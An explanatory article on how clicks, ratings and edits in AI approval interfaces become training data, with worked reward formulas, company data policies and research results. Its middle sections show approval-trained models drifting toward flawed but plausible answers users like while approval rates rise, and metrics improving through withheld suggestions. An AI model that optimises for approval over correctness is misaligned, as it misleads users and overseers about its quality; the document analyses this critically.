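# How the design of approval interfaces shapes what AI models learn

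## How does a click on an approval screen become training data?

An approval interface is the screen and controls a person uses to accept, reject, edit or comment on what an AI model proposes. Coding assistants show a change to a file beside buttons to keep or discard it. Email assistants draft a message and wait for someone to press Send. Agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps, ask before running a command. These controls let people get work done while keeping some control over the software. Some developers also collect the responses and train later models on them, so the layout of the screen affects what those models learn. Few studies appear to have varied the interface and measured the effect on the trained model. Most of the evidence comes from companies' measurements of their own products, from simulations, and from inference about how interfaces, responses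 and training affect one another.

### From proposal to updated model

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a function that misreads dates. The model receives her request and some surrounding code (the context) and produces a change to six lines (the proposal). Her editor displays the change with Accept and Reject buttons. She presses Accept after four seconds, because the quickest way to check the fix is to apply it and run the tests. The tests pass, but ten minutes later she notices that one of the six lines fails on dates before 1970 and rewrites it.

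The editor records only the parts of this episode that it was programmed to log. A minimal record holds the context, the proposal, the word "accept" and a time. A fuller one would also hold the four seconds, the test result and the later rewrite. A script then gives the record a label, a value the training system can use, such as 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. With the minimal record, the script labels all six lines 1, including the one she replaced.

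*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the full process for Composer, the coding model in the Cursor code editor. The editor records user interactions as signals, and a data pipeline sends them to the training system. The team distils billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The loop takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that the team is training. In a live A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own deployment figures, and both measure what happens after the click. The team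 has not published the formula that turns its signals into a reward.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source training system that follows a simpler version of the same path. One component receives requests, responses and accept-or-reject events, another computes an immediate reward from the feedback, and a third updates the model's weights.

Developers have a good deal of discretion in how they turn an event into a label. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and gives a general description of this step. The interface's buttons, sliders or sensors record a raw measurement *m*. A translation algorithm φ then turns *m* into a target (the piece of behaviour that the feedback is about) and a value (usually a number). The algorithm can be trivial for a button,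 but for a sentence typed by a user it needs a model of its own, such as a sentiment classifier that outputs −1, 0 or +1.

In the date example, *m* is a press of Accept and the value is 1, but the target could be each of the six lines, the whole change, or the decision to edit that function. The click does not specify which, so whoever writes φ has to choose. The framework is conceptual and describes the possible choices, but it does not establish how much each one changes a trained model.

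### What each training method needs

Supervised fine-tuning takes a context *x* and an example output *y* and adjusts the model's weights to make *y* more likely in that context. It does this by raising log π(*y* | *x*), where π is the policy, meaning the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each context. An accepted proposal can serve as *y*, and so can a user's final edited version. A rejected proposal gives the model nothing to imitate, so a developer who uses supervised fine-tuning alone has to discard the rejections.

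Preference optimisation uses two outputs for the same context, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, π₀. For each output it computes log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)], which measures how much more probable the output has become since training began. It then trains the model to make this value higher for the better output than for the worse one. A proposal and the user's corrected version (an edit pair) can serve as the two outputs if the developer assumes that the correction is an improvement. A lone Accept can't be used this way because there is no second output to compare with the accepted one.

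In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the training system assigns it a number *r*, and outputs with higher *r* become more likely. Cursor trained its autocomplete model with policy-gradient methods, the simplest of which move the weights in proportion to *r* times the gradient of log π(*y* | *x*), the direction that makes the output more probable. The number can come directly from a logged event or from a reward model, which predicts how a person would have rated the output. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) gives an example of product ratings being used to train reward models: OpenAI collected feedback on non-factual answers through ChatGPT's rating features, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

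### The responses an interface can offer

The table lists the usual responses and the training that each could be used for. The last column covers what is technically possible, whether or not any given company does it.

| Response | What the software can record | What makes it easy or costly | What it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The proposal, the time taken, whether the text survives later | A keyboard shortcut or default button lowers the cost; having to open the full change first raises it | Fine-tuning on the proposal; reinforcement learning with a high reward |
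| Reject | The proposal and the refusal, seldom the cause | Cheap if the user can simply type on; costly if refusing means starting the task again | Reinforcement learning with a low reward; the worse half of a pair if another output wins in the same context |
| Edit | The edit pair, and an edit cost such as the number of words changed | Cheap when the user can edit in place; if she has to copy the text elsewhere, the log loses her final version | Fine-tuning on the final version; a preference pair; a reward that falls as edit cost rises |
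| Regenerate | Both outputs, and any verdict on which is better | One click, plus one more if the screen asks for a comparison | A preference pair, once the user has indicated a winner |
| Give a reason | Free text or a ticked category | Typing takes effort; preset categories take a click and narrow the answer | Reinforcement learning, after a person or model has translated the text into a value |
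| Thumbs up or down | The rating, sometimes the whole conversation | One click, but optional and outside the task | Reinforcement learning, directly or through a reward model; fine-tuning on well-rated outputs |
| "Don't ask again" | A saved rule, then a string of automatic accepts | One click that removes all the later ones | Very little, since the later accepts reflect the rule |
| No response | Time on screen, a closed window, or nothing at all | Free | Any method, but only on an assumption about what silence means |

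People seem to give feedback more often when it takes less effort. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had submitted feedback. Thumbs ratings were the most common kind, at 76.0%, and 62.9% had answered the question that appeared after they regenerated a response, which asked whether the new one was better, the same or worse. Only 29.0% had ever written open-text feedback. Of those who used the thumbs, 53.3% did so in at least about half of their sessions, compared with 26.4% of those who wrote text. Cooper and Zafiroglu interpret this as a sign that the interface encourages quick, individual ratings.

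That reading is plausible, but the survey cannot prove it. The answers are self-reported, the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users, and nobody varied the interface, so some of the gap may exist only because people more often have a verdict than an explanation. By May 2024, OpenAI had made written feedback easier to give and narrower by replacing the open text box that followed a thumbs-down with a set of categories.

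Optional ratings are further complicated because users choose which outputs to rate, whereas the developer knows how the system selects the outputs it asks about. Metz and colleagues suggest that an unprompted thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably marks a very good or very bad answer and should be treated differently from a reply to a direct question. They also note that a developer can interpret non-engagement as silent agreement. This seems a risky default for an approval screen, since a user who never read the draft may give no response, just like one who was content with it.

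### Permission to act and judgements of quality

An approval button often records a single answer to two different questions, whether the AI may take an action and whether the action is good. A developer may allow a command because it is harmless, even though she thinks it is pointless. She may also refuse a sound database change on a Friday afternoon because she doesn't want to risk problems over the weekend. People who face many such prompts may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The two questions are harder to separate for an email draft, because pressing Send both authorises the message and, more or less, endorses its wording.

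Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide describes in unusual detail how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, logs permission decisions. Each decision is logged as "accept" or "reject", along with its source. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the interactive version logs that choice once, as a lasting approval by the user. Each later command that matches the saved rule is also logged as an "accept", but with the source "config". The same value covers administrators' policies, inherently safe tools and several other causes, and the event does not show which applied. Dismissing the prompt without answering is logged as a "reject".

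An analyst who counted accepts in such a log could find 201 approvals when a person had said yes once and a rule had matched 200 times. The analyst would need the source field to identify and drop the 200 automatic approvals. Claude Code also writes a separate event when a tool finishes, with a flag for success or failure and an identifier that links it to the permission decision, so the analyst can distinguish whether the person allowed a command from whether it worked. Neither event records whether the person thought the command was a good idea. The logs go to monitoring systems that the customer chooses, and Anthropic does not describe them as training data.

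### What companies say they train on

A company may log an event without having permission to train on it, or have permission and still not train on it. For example, GitHub's *Additional telemetry*, an archived text from 2021, lists suggestions "accepted, modified and accepted, or dismissed" among the events collected by the extension for its coding assistant, Copilot. Two years later, GitHub (2023) said that it used engagement data to tune ranking and sorting algorithms, and that individual subscribers could opt in to having their code used for training.

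GitHub reversed this default on 24 April 2026 and now trains on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. The data it may use include outputs "accepted or modified by you", thumbs ratings, the code around the cursor and navigation patterns. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, and earlier opt-outs still hold. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users who do not opt out grant a training licence to GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, and opting out stops collection from that point on. Dismissed suggestions, which the 2021 text named, are not named in the 2026 list, although its broader wording ("interactions with Copilot features") could cover them.

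GitHub reports that over the past year it began training on interaction data from Microsoft employees and saw acceptance rates rise in several programming languages. This is evidence from deployment that the data changed the model. However, GitHub gives no figures, and a higher acceptance rate could mean that the code is better or only that people accept it more readily.

Other companies' rules for individual users differ in their defaults:

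- OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on content from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless the user opts out.
- Anthropic's *Data usage* says that the company trains on consumer accounts, including their Claude Code sessions, when the user has the relevant setting on.
- Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* names "editor actions", along with prompts and code, among the data that may train its models when Privacy Mode is off.
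- Google lets users of its Gemini apps control, in their activity settings, whether their data improve its AI.

These statements grant or withhold permission to use data for training. Apart from Cursor's account of Composer, they do not explain whether or how an accept or a reject becomes a label. OpenAI and Anthropic, like GitHub, exclude business customers by default, so the responses available for training come disproportionately from people on individual plans, who may work and approve things differently from staff at a large company.

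These defaults often don't cover rating buttons. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training gives a thumbs up or down, OpenAI can still train on the entire conversation. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes a similar exception for business customers, whose account owners can switch the buttons off. In the code editor Zed, rating a conversation counts as consent, and the company does not store unrated conversations. Microsoft's Copilot assistant sends only the thumbs up or down at the first click, and sends the rest when the user presses Submit. OpenAI's Playground, a test page for developers, shows a thumbs-down button if the organisation has enabled feedback. Without a thumbs-up button beside it, that button would collect only complaints.

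Similar-looking controls can have different consequences for training, even within one company. Anthropic may train its models on a thumbs rating, but it says that it cannot train them on answers to "How is Claude doing this session?", a question Claude Code sometimes displays.

### Labelling without meaning to

In most of these arrangements, the user is answering a practical question, such as whether to accept a fix for a date bug or send an email. The company later turns her answer into a label on a server, under terms she may have skimmed months ago. Companies disclose this labelling in a policy or on a settings page, so it is hidden only in the sense that the disclosure is not on the screen where she clicks.

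Metz and colleagues have a category for feedback that people give without intending to teach. In one of their examples, the owner of a household robot cleans something again after the robot has finished. The owner only wants it clean, but a learning system could infer that the robot did the job badly. A developer who rewrites one line of an accepted change gives much the same kind of feedback.

Little is known about how many users realise that their clicks can become training data. Among 78 respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason, given by 34.6%, was that they didn't know about the option. Those who wrote open-text feedback most often gave "contribute to AI development" as their main motive, so they evidently knew that their feedback might be used for this. Both findings concern controls used only for feedback. The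 survey did not cover buttons such as Accept or Send, where awareness is probably lower because the button has another purpose.

ChatGPT's users also couldn't change a rating after submitting it, even if they later learned the answer was wrong. The developer with the date bug corrected her line, but the correction reaches the training data only if her editor was still logging ten minutes after the click.

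## What does a model learn from approve and reject alone?

If the developer in the date example had rejected the six-line change, the five correct lines would have received the same 0 as the faulty one. A binary label leaves out which part was wrong, how wrong it was and what would have been right. A clumsy variable name can produce the same 0 as a deleted database. An approved draft gets a 1 whether it is barely tolerable or perfect.

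A rejection doesn't show which line was wrong, but developers can partly make up for this by collecting many decisions. In policy-gradient training, rejecting a six-line change makes all six lines less likely. Over many proposals, the correct lines also appear in accepted changes and regain the probability they lost, while a habit that appears mostly in rejected changes keeps losing it. Collecting more decisions helps less with the lack of a correction. After a rejection makes one output less likely, the model still has to produce a better one by chance, whereas an edit pair would already contain it.

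### Cursor's reward for autocomplete

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The team takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The team works this fast because the policy-gradient calculation requires on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model, so each update makes the earlier data out of date.

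They illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Showing nothing earns 0, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The same calculation works for any threshold *t*. With rewards of 1 − *t* and −*t*, the expected reward is

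(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. Only the ratio of the two rewards affects the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 would also give 25%.

Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code. Size has to be included somewhere because the simple version, *p* − *t*, has no term for usefulness. Under that version, a closing bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance earns 0.25, even though the function would save far more typing.

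Jackson and colleagues pick 25% only as an example. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Suppose she needs *v* seconds to read a suggestion, *w* seconds to write the code herself and *e* seconds to fix the suggestion after accepting it. Showing it costs her *v* + *pe* + (1 − *p*)*w* seconds on average, and hiding it costs *w*. Showing it therefore saves time only if

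*p* > *v* / (*w* − *e*).

Any time she spends waiting for the suggestion adds to *v*. If reading takes 2 seconds, writing takes 20 and fixing takes 12, the threshold is 25%. If the suggestion would save her 40 seconds instead of 8, the threshold drops to 5%. A single value of *t* is therefore a compromise between very different suggestions. The times are also hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variance, so they used the probability of acceptance alone.

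For ordinary typing, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, used a reward of the same form but included length. For a suggestion of *L* characters, the reward is (1 − α)*L* − β if it is accepted and −α*L* − β if it is ignored, where α is the penalty for reading each character and β the penalty for looking up. The threshold is therefore α + β/*L*, which with their default values is about 19% for one character and 10% for five. When they measured nine people typing, a glance at a suggestion slowed them by about 10 milliseconds if it matched what they meant to type and 50 if it did not, regardless of its length. In simulations with an idealised user and real text, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning produced faster typing than a fixed confidence threshold. This suggests that an elaborate reward is not always worth the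 trouble, though the result may not carry over to Cursor, because code suggestions take longer to read than single words.

### Fewer suggestions or better ones?

Cursor's new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. An accept rate can rise because the suggestions are better or because the model withholds suggestions that would probably have been wrong. If both figures are relative changes and the two models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. Withholding suggestions could explain nearly all of the increase in the accept rate. If Cursor had kept the old model and added a perfect filter, which removed 21% of suggestions but none that a user would have accepted, the rate would have risen by 1/0.79 − 1, or about 27%.

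So abstention could account for nearly all of the gain. Some suggestions probably improved too, since no real filter is perfect, but we can't tell how many from the published figures. Showing fewer unwanted suggestions still helps the programmer, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

GitHub's Copilot has used abstention on its own. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's last response, and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Mozannar and colleagues tested a more elaborate filter on records of 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. The filter could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those. They calculated that hiding them would have raised the accept rate from 22.5% to 45.6%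 without changing any suggestions.

They expect that figure to be an overestimate, and it does look too high. Their formula deducts 4.6% of the *accepted* suggestions as wrongly hidden. But 8.7% of the hidden half is 4.6% of *all* suggestions, or about a fifth of the accepted ones. Deducting those gives an accept rate of about 38%, which is still a very large rise, even though the product writes exactly the same code.

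The same study shows that choosing which suggestion to display by predicted acceptance can favor short fragments over complete solutions. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, each cut off at every possible length. Ideally the full solution would score highest. When the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems, and was a single token for at least 40. A short fragment is more likely to be accepted because it contains less that could be wrong. The prediction model had seen only suggestions that Copilot chose to show, which may have exaggerated the effect.

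### Training only on approved outputs

Some developers discard the rejections and fine-tune on the approved outputs, partly for stability. Training can keep lowering the log-probability of a bad output without limit, and according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), such negative examples can severely damage a model. The paper also shows that removing them leaves a form of supervised fine-tuning that is stable because its objective has an upper limit.

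The effect of this training is easy to work out in an ideal case. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the initial model produces output *y* in some context, and *a*(*y*) the probability that a user approves it. The developer samples many outputs, shows them to users and keeps the approved ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of *y* among those is π₀(*y*)*a*(*y*), divided by the same product summed over all outputs. A model that fits this data perfectly will reproduce those shares:

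π₁(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) *a*(*y*).

If the developer repeats the process with fresh outputs from each new model, every round multiplies by *a*(*y*) again. After *k* rounds,

π*ₖ*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) *a*(*y*)*ᵏ*.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) gives the same update for numerical rewards. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) analyses how quickly the update converges.

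Over *k* rounds, a small difference in approval can become a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a model gives a sound answer to a question 80% of the time, and users approve that answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it is hedged and a little dull. The model gives a flawed but plausible answer the other 20% of the time, and users approve that one 80% of the time. The ratio of flawed to sound answers starts at 0.25, and each round multiplies it by 0.8/0.6.

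| Rounds of training | Share of flawed answers | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 25% | 65% |
| 5 | 51% | 70% |
| 10 | 82% | 76% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% |

A developer who watched only the approval rate would see steady progress. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact training on successes cannot lower the success rate, and the table is consistent with this if "success" means approval. In this one-step setting, the gain in each round equals the variance of the approval probabilities divided by their mean. In the first round, the gain is 0.0064/0.64, or one percentage point.

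Russo adds that when the method fails, the failure is visible because the policy hardly changes. In this example, the policy changes a great deal and the measured success rate rises, so that warning sign never appears. He also finds that turning a graded return into a pass or fail can speed up improvement but risks pulling the model away from the true objective. An approval button similarly reduces a user's opinion to approve or reject.

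Brun and Sun prove that repeated training of this kind converges to the best option already in the initial policy. An output with zero initial probability stays at zero, so the method can only select among existing behaviours. The speed depends on the gap between approval rates. If the rates were 70% and 72% instead of 60% and 80%, the flawed answer would need about 50 rounds to reach half of all answers. A company that retrained twice a year would take 25 years to run 50 rounds, while one that retrained every two hours could do it in about four days. However, a single update in a fast loop normally changes the model much less than the complete refit assumed here.

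The drift occurs only if users sometimes accept and sometimes reject the same output. If they always accepted some outputs and always rejected the rest, *a*(*y*) would be 1 or 0, and raising it to a power would change nothing. The first round would remove the rejected outputs, and later rounds would not change the model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this result the filtered model and treats it as the ideal target because it keeps the original proportions among the acceptable outputs.

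Reinforcement learning on a binary reward doesn't necessarily reach that target. Any mixture of acceptable outputs earns the maximum reward, as does repeating a single acceptable output, so the reward does not encourage variety. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Dymetman argues that if the model cannot represent the filtered version exactly, weakening the penalty tends to concentrate the model on a few outputs. In his toy example with five outputs, as the penalty weakens, a policy that is right 98% of the time but nearly always gives the same answer eventually beats one that is right 93% of the time and keeps almost all the original variety.

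Experiments on tasks with automatically checkable answers support the same conclusion. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on correct answers alone quickly made outputs shorter and less varied. Training on incorrect answers alone preserved variety, and models reasoned best when trained on both. User approvals are noisier than checked answers, so the size of these effects could differ, but discarding rejections would probably still reduce variety somewhat.

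### What if the assumptions fail?

The table assumes perfect fitting, fresh samples in every round and constant approval rates. Without fresh samples, a developer who trained repeatedly on the first batch of approved outputs would apply *a*(*y*) only once, and the flawed answer would stay at 25%. The effect of imperfect fitting is harder to predict because a real model generalises. Approving a confident tone in one context may spread it to others, and the drift could be faster or slower than the formula predicts.

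Developers also mix in other data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that offer several pictures and later train on the one the user picks. With many pictures to choose from, *t* rounds of this have the same effect as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight 1/*t* for departing from the initial model, so the penalty weakens with each round. If the developer trains only on picked outputs, the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs. Adding reference data in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the reference.

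The same remedy works in the example. If half of each round's training data came from the initial model's unfiltered answers, the flawed share would settle at about 26%. But the developer would also lose most of the benefit in cases where users approve the better answer more often, because the unfiltered answers limit good changes as well as bad ones.

Approval rates can change too. Users may learn to spot the flaw, which would slow the drift, or they may get used to it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent the second possibility by letting preferences move towards whatever the generative model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early lead becomes locked in, and which output wins depends on the starting point. With enough reference data, there is only one stable outcome. They test this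 on small image and text models with simulated preferences. They assume the drift in taste, so the size of this effect among real users of an approval interface remains unknown.

### Using thumbs up and thumbs down without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can use rejections without pairs of outputs to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Like DPO, KTO measures how much each rated output's log-probability has changed since training began (*r*). DPO compares this change with that of the rejected output in a pair, while KTO compares it with *z*₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved from its starting point on average. For a thumbs up, training increases σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)), and for a thumbs down it increases σ(β(*z*₀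 − *r*)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the curve flattens. If the model makes an approved output more likely through a crude change that also shifts everything else, *z*₀ rises too and cancels the gain.

The curve is flat at both ends, so outputs whose *r* is very far from *z*₀ have almost no influence on training. This is useful when a label is wrong, because the mistake barely affects the model. However, KTO can also fail to learn from examples that are correct but difficult. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary or noisy feedback and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs.

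They also weight approved and rejected outputs separately, and advise choosing weights that make the approved outputs count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the rejected ones. At the 22.5% accept rate in the Copilot data, each accept would need 3.4 to 5.2 times the weight of a reject.

In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. A 7-billion-parameter KTO model still did as well as its DPO counterpart after up to 90% of the desirable examples were removed. In another test, which kept only one output per prompt and so cut the data by 72%, the KTO model's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. These are good results for a method that uses less information, but the labels came from existing comparison datasets, in which a "desirable" output was one that somebody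 had preferred to an alternative. The experiments therefore show that a developer can do without pairs, but not that a click made in the middle of other work is as informative as a considered comparison.

KTO would also favor the flawed answer in the earlier example. If approvals and rejections have equal weight, its first update reinforces an output in proportion to the output's approval rate minus its rejection rate, which is 0.2 for the sound answer and 0.6 for the flawed one. Cursor's simple reward also favors the flawed answer, by 0.55 to 0.35. Rejections reflect the same preference as approvals, so adding them can improve stability and variety without changing which answer is favored.

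### When does noisy feedback still improve a model?

Researchers often describe user feedback as noisy, a word that covers two different problems. The first is accidental clicks. If 10% of clicks are slips, whether the user meant to approve or reject, approval rates of 60% and 80% become 58% and 74%. The order is the same, training in the ideal case moves in the same direction, and more data will average out the slips. The second problem is an error that depends on the output, like the preference for the flawed answer in the example. Collecting more clicks only reinforces this kind of error in the model.

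*CleanRM* (2026) deals with the second kind in reward models trained on clicks and likes. Where wrong labels are frequent enough, they dominate the gradient and the reward model memorises them. It generally isn't possible to find where this happens from the noisy data alone, so the method calibrates with a small set of clean labels. Designers of an approval interface could collect such labels by asking a few people to check a sample of outputs properly.

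Some of the apparent noise in approvals and rejections is information about the user. Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the code and the suggestion. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when they added what the programmer was doing at the time, which 21 participants had labelled from recordings. A rejection may therefore mean that the programmer was reading documentation. In autocomplete, continuing to type also counts as a rejection.

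Evidence on whether such feedback improves models is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) extracted feedback from real conversations and found that training on it raised scores on MTBench, a set of conversational questions, but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that measurement is part of the problem. Revisions made with access to the feedback fixed the targeted problems far more often than those made without it, yet AI judges frequently preferred the inferior versions. This is a good reason to distrust some of the negative results, but it is weaker support for approve and reject buttons, because a thumbs down doesn't let users name the problem as they can in conversation.

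Meta's production experience suggests caution about thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained predictors of several user responses, including thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user continued the conversation. They kept only the predictors for thumbs up and continuing, and used them to select fine-tuning examples. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators because the user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering. Seven of the eight publicly released models increased engagement in A/B tests, but those tests measured the whole process and cannot isolate the contribution of thumbs ratings.

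Cursor uses accepted suggestions directly in reinforcement learning, while Nie and colleagues consider doing the same with their signals an open problem. Autocomplete responses are probably easier to learn from because users accept or reject nearly every suggestion within seconds, and they are judging a small piece of text that they need to be right. Reacting to a chat character is optional, and the user may be rewarding the joke, the character or the conversation so far.

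In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated how bad approvals affect models over time. In 127 runs of up to a year, small language models did 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most runs used a simulated online shop. When attempts were judged by their true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

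The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all the models start at about the same level. In 20 runs, a separate small model read the user's reaction and decided which attempts to accept. Seven of these runs trained on a failed attempt on the first night, typically after the user politely thanked the assistant for trying. Six of the seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the small model never accepted any attempts to train on. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a subtler skill might not collapse so abruptly.

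The results were worse when users couldn't see the outcome. In a customer-service simulation, customers thanked the agent without knowing whether it had made the right change in the database. The judge correctly read their thanks as approval, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcome also lowered the rate, to 13%, apparently because most of the successes came from one type of task, so bad approvals explain only part of the decline. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

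Strict approval also had a drawback, because the models' early gains didn't last. In the shop, Kongsilp's most careful judge accepted only clear verdicts, and in four of its five runs no more than 10% of the accepted attempts were failures. Those four models scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. They were training on about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome decided which attempts were accepted. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell. The small number of accepted attempts is the most obvious explanation, but models in an earlier experiment had even fewer and held their gains for the full two weeks it lasted.

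## What do edits teach, and when do they mislead?

If the developer with the date bug had rewritten the faulty line before accepting the change, her code editor could have stored both versions, including the correction that a click on Reject leaves out. Users produce this data without being paid because they need the corrected text for their own work. For the same reason, they may stop editing as soon as the text is usable, or add a fact that the model never had.

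### One email, scored three ways

Suppose Ana asks an email assistant to tell Sam that the meeting has moved to Thursday. The assistant proposes:

> Hi Sam, I am writing to let you know that the meeting has moved to Tuesday. Thanks, Ana

She changes it and presses Send:

> Hi Sam, the meeting has moved to Thursday. Thanks, Ana

Her request is *x*, the proposal is *y* and the edited version is *y′*. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that such a record contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately.

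**Imitation** treats Ana's version as an example to copy. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log π(*y′* | *x*).

If training raises the model's log-probability for her version from −20 to −17, the loss falls from 20 to 17. The proposal doesn't affect this loss.

**Preference learning** treats her version as better than the proposal. With DPO, the loss is

−log σ(β [log π(*y′* | *x*)/π₀(*y′* | *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)]).

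Before training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of Ana's version from −20 to −17 and lowers that of the proposal from −12 to −13. The bracket is then 3 + 1 = 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.51. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would also be 0.51 if her version had dropped to −21 and the proposal to −17. Preference learning can therefore reduce its loss while making the edited text less likely.

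**Learning from cost** uses only the amount of editing. The edit cost *c* is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn *y* into *y′*, often divided by the length of *y*. Ana deleted eight words and replaced one, and the proposal had 18 words, so *c* = 9/18 = 0.5. A separate model *f* learns to predict such costs by minimising (*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)². The policy then generates its own outputs and minimises the average of

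*f*(*x*, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where the second term penalises departures from the initial model. Ana's wording affects training only through the number 0.5, so the model has to find a better email by itself.

Eight of her nine changes removed padding, and the ninth corrected the day. The wrong day could have made Sam miss the meeting, yet correcting it accounts for only a ninth of the cost. If she had corrected only the day, the cost would have been 0.06, and the draft would have looked nearly perfect.

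### Treating an edit as an improvement

Imitation assumes that Ana's version is what the assistant should have written. Preference learning needs only the weaker assumption that it is better than the proposal, an idea that predates language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems whose users return a slightly improved result, such as a corrected machine translation. They measured the quality of this feedback by the share of the possible improvement that the user makes. If *U* is the value of a result to the user and *y\** is the best possible result, the feedback is α-informative when

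*U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*) ≥ α [*U*(*y\**) − *U*(*y*)] − ξ.

For example, if the draft is worth 40, the edited version 55 and the ideal 100, the user has made 15 of the 60 possible points of improvement, so α is 0.25. The term ξ allows for exceptions, including edits that make the text worse. For a simple linear model of *U*, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average shortfall from the ideal after *T* rounds is at most

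(average ξ)/α + *K*/(α√*T*),

where *K* is a constant. A user who makes half as much of the possible improvement doubles the second term, and the system needs four times as many rounds to compensate. More rounds don't reduce the first term unless the exceptions become smaller or rarer.

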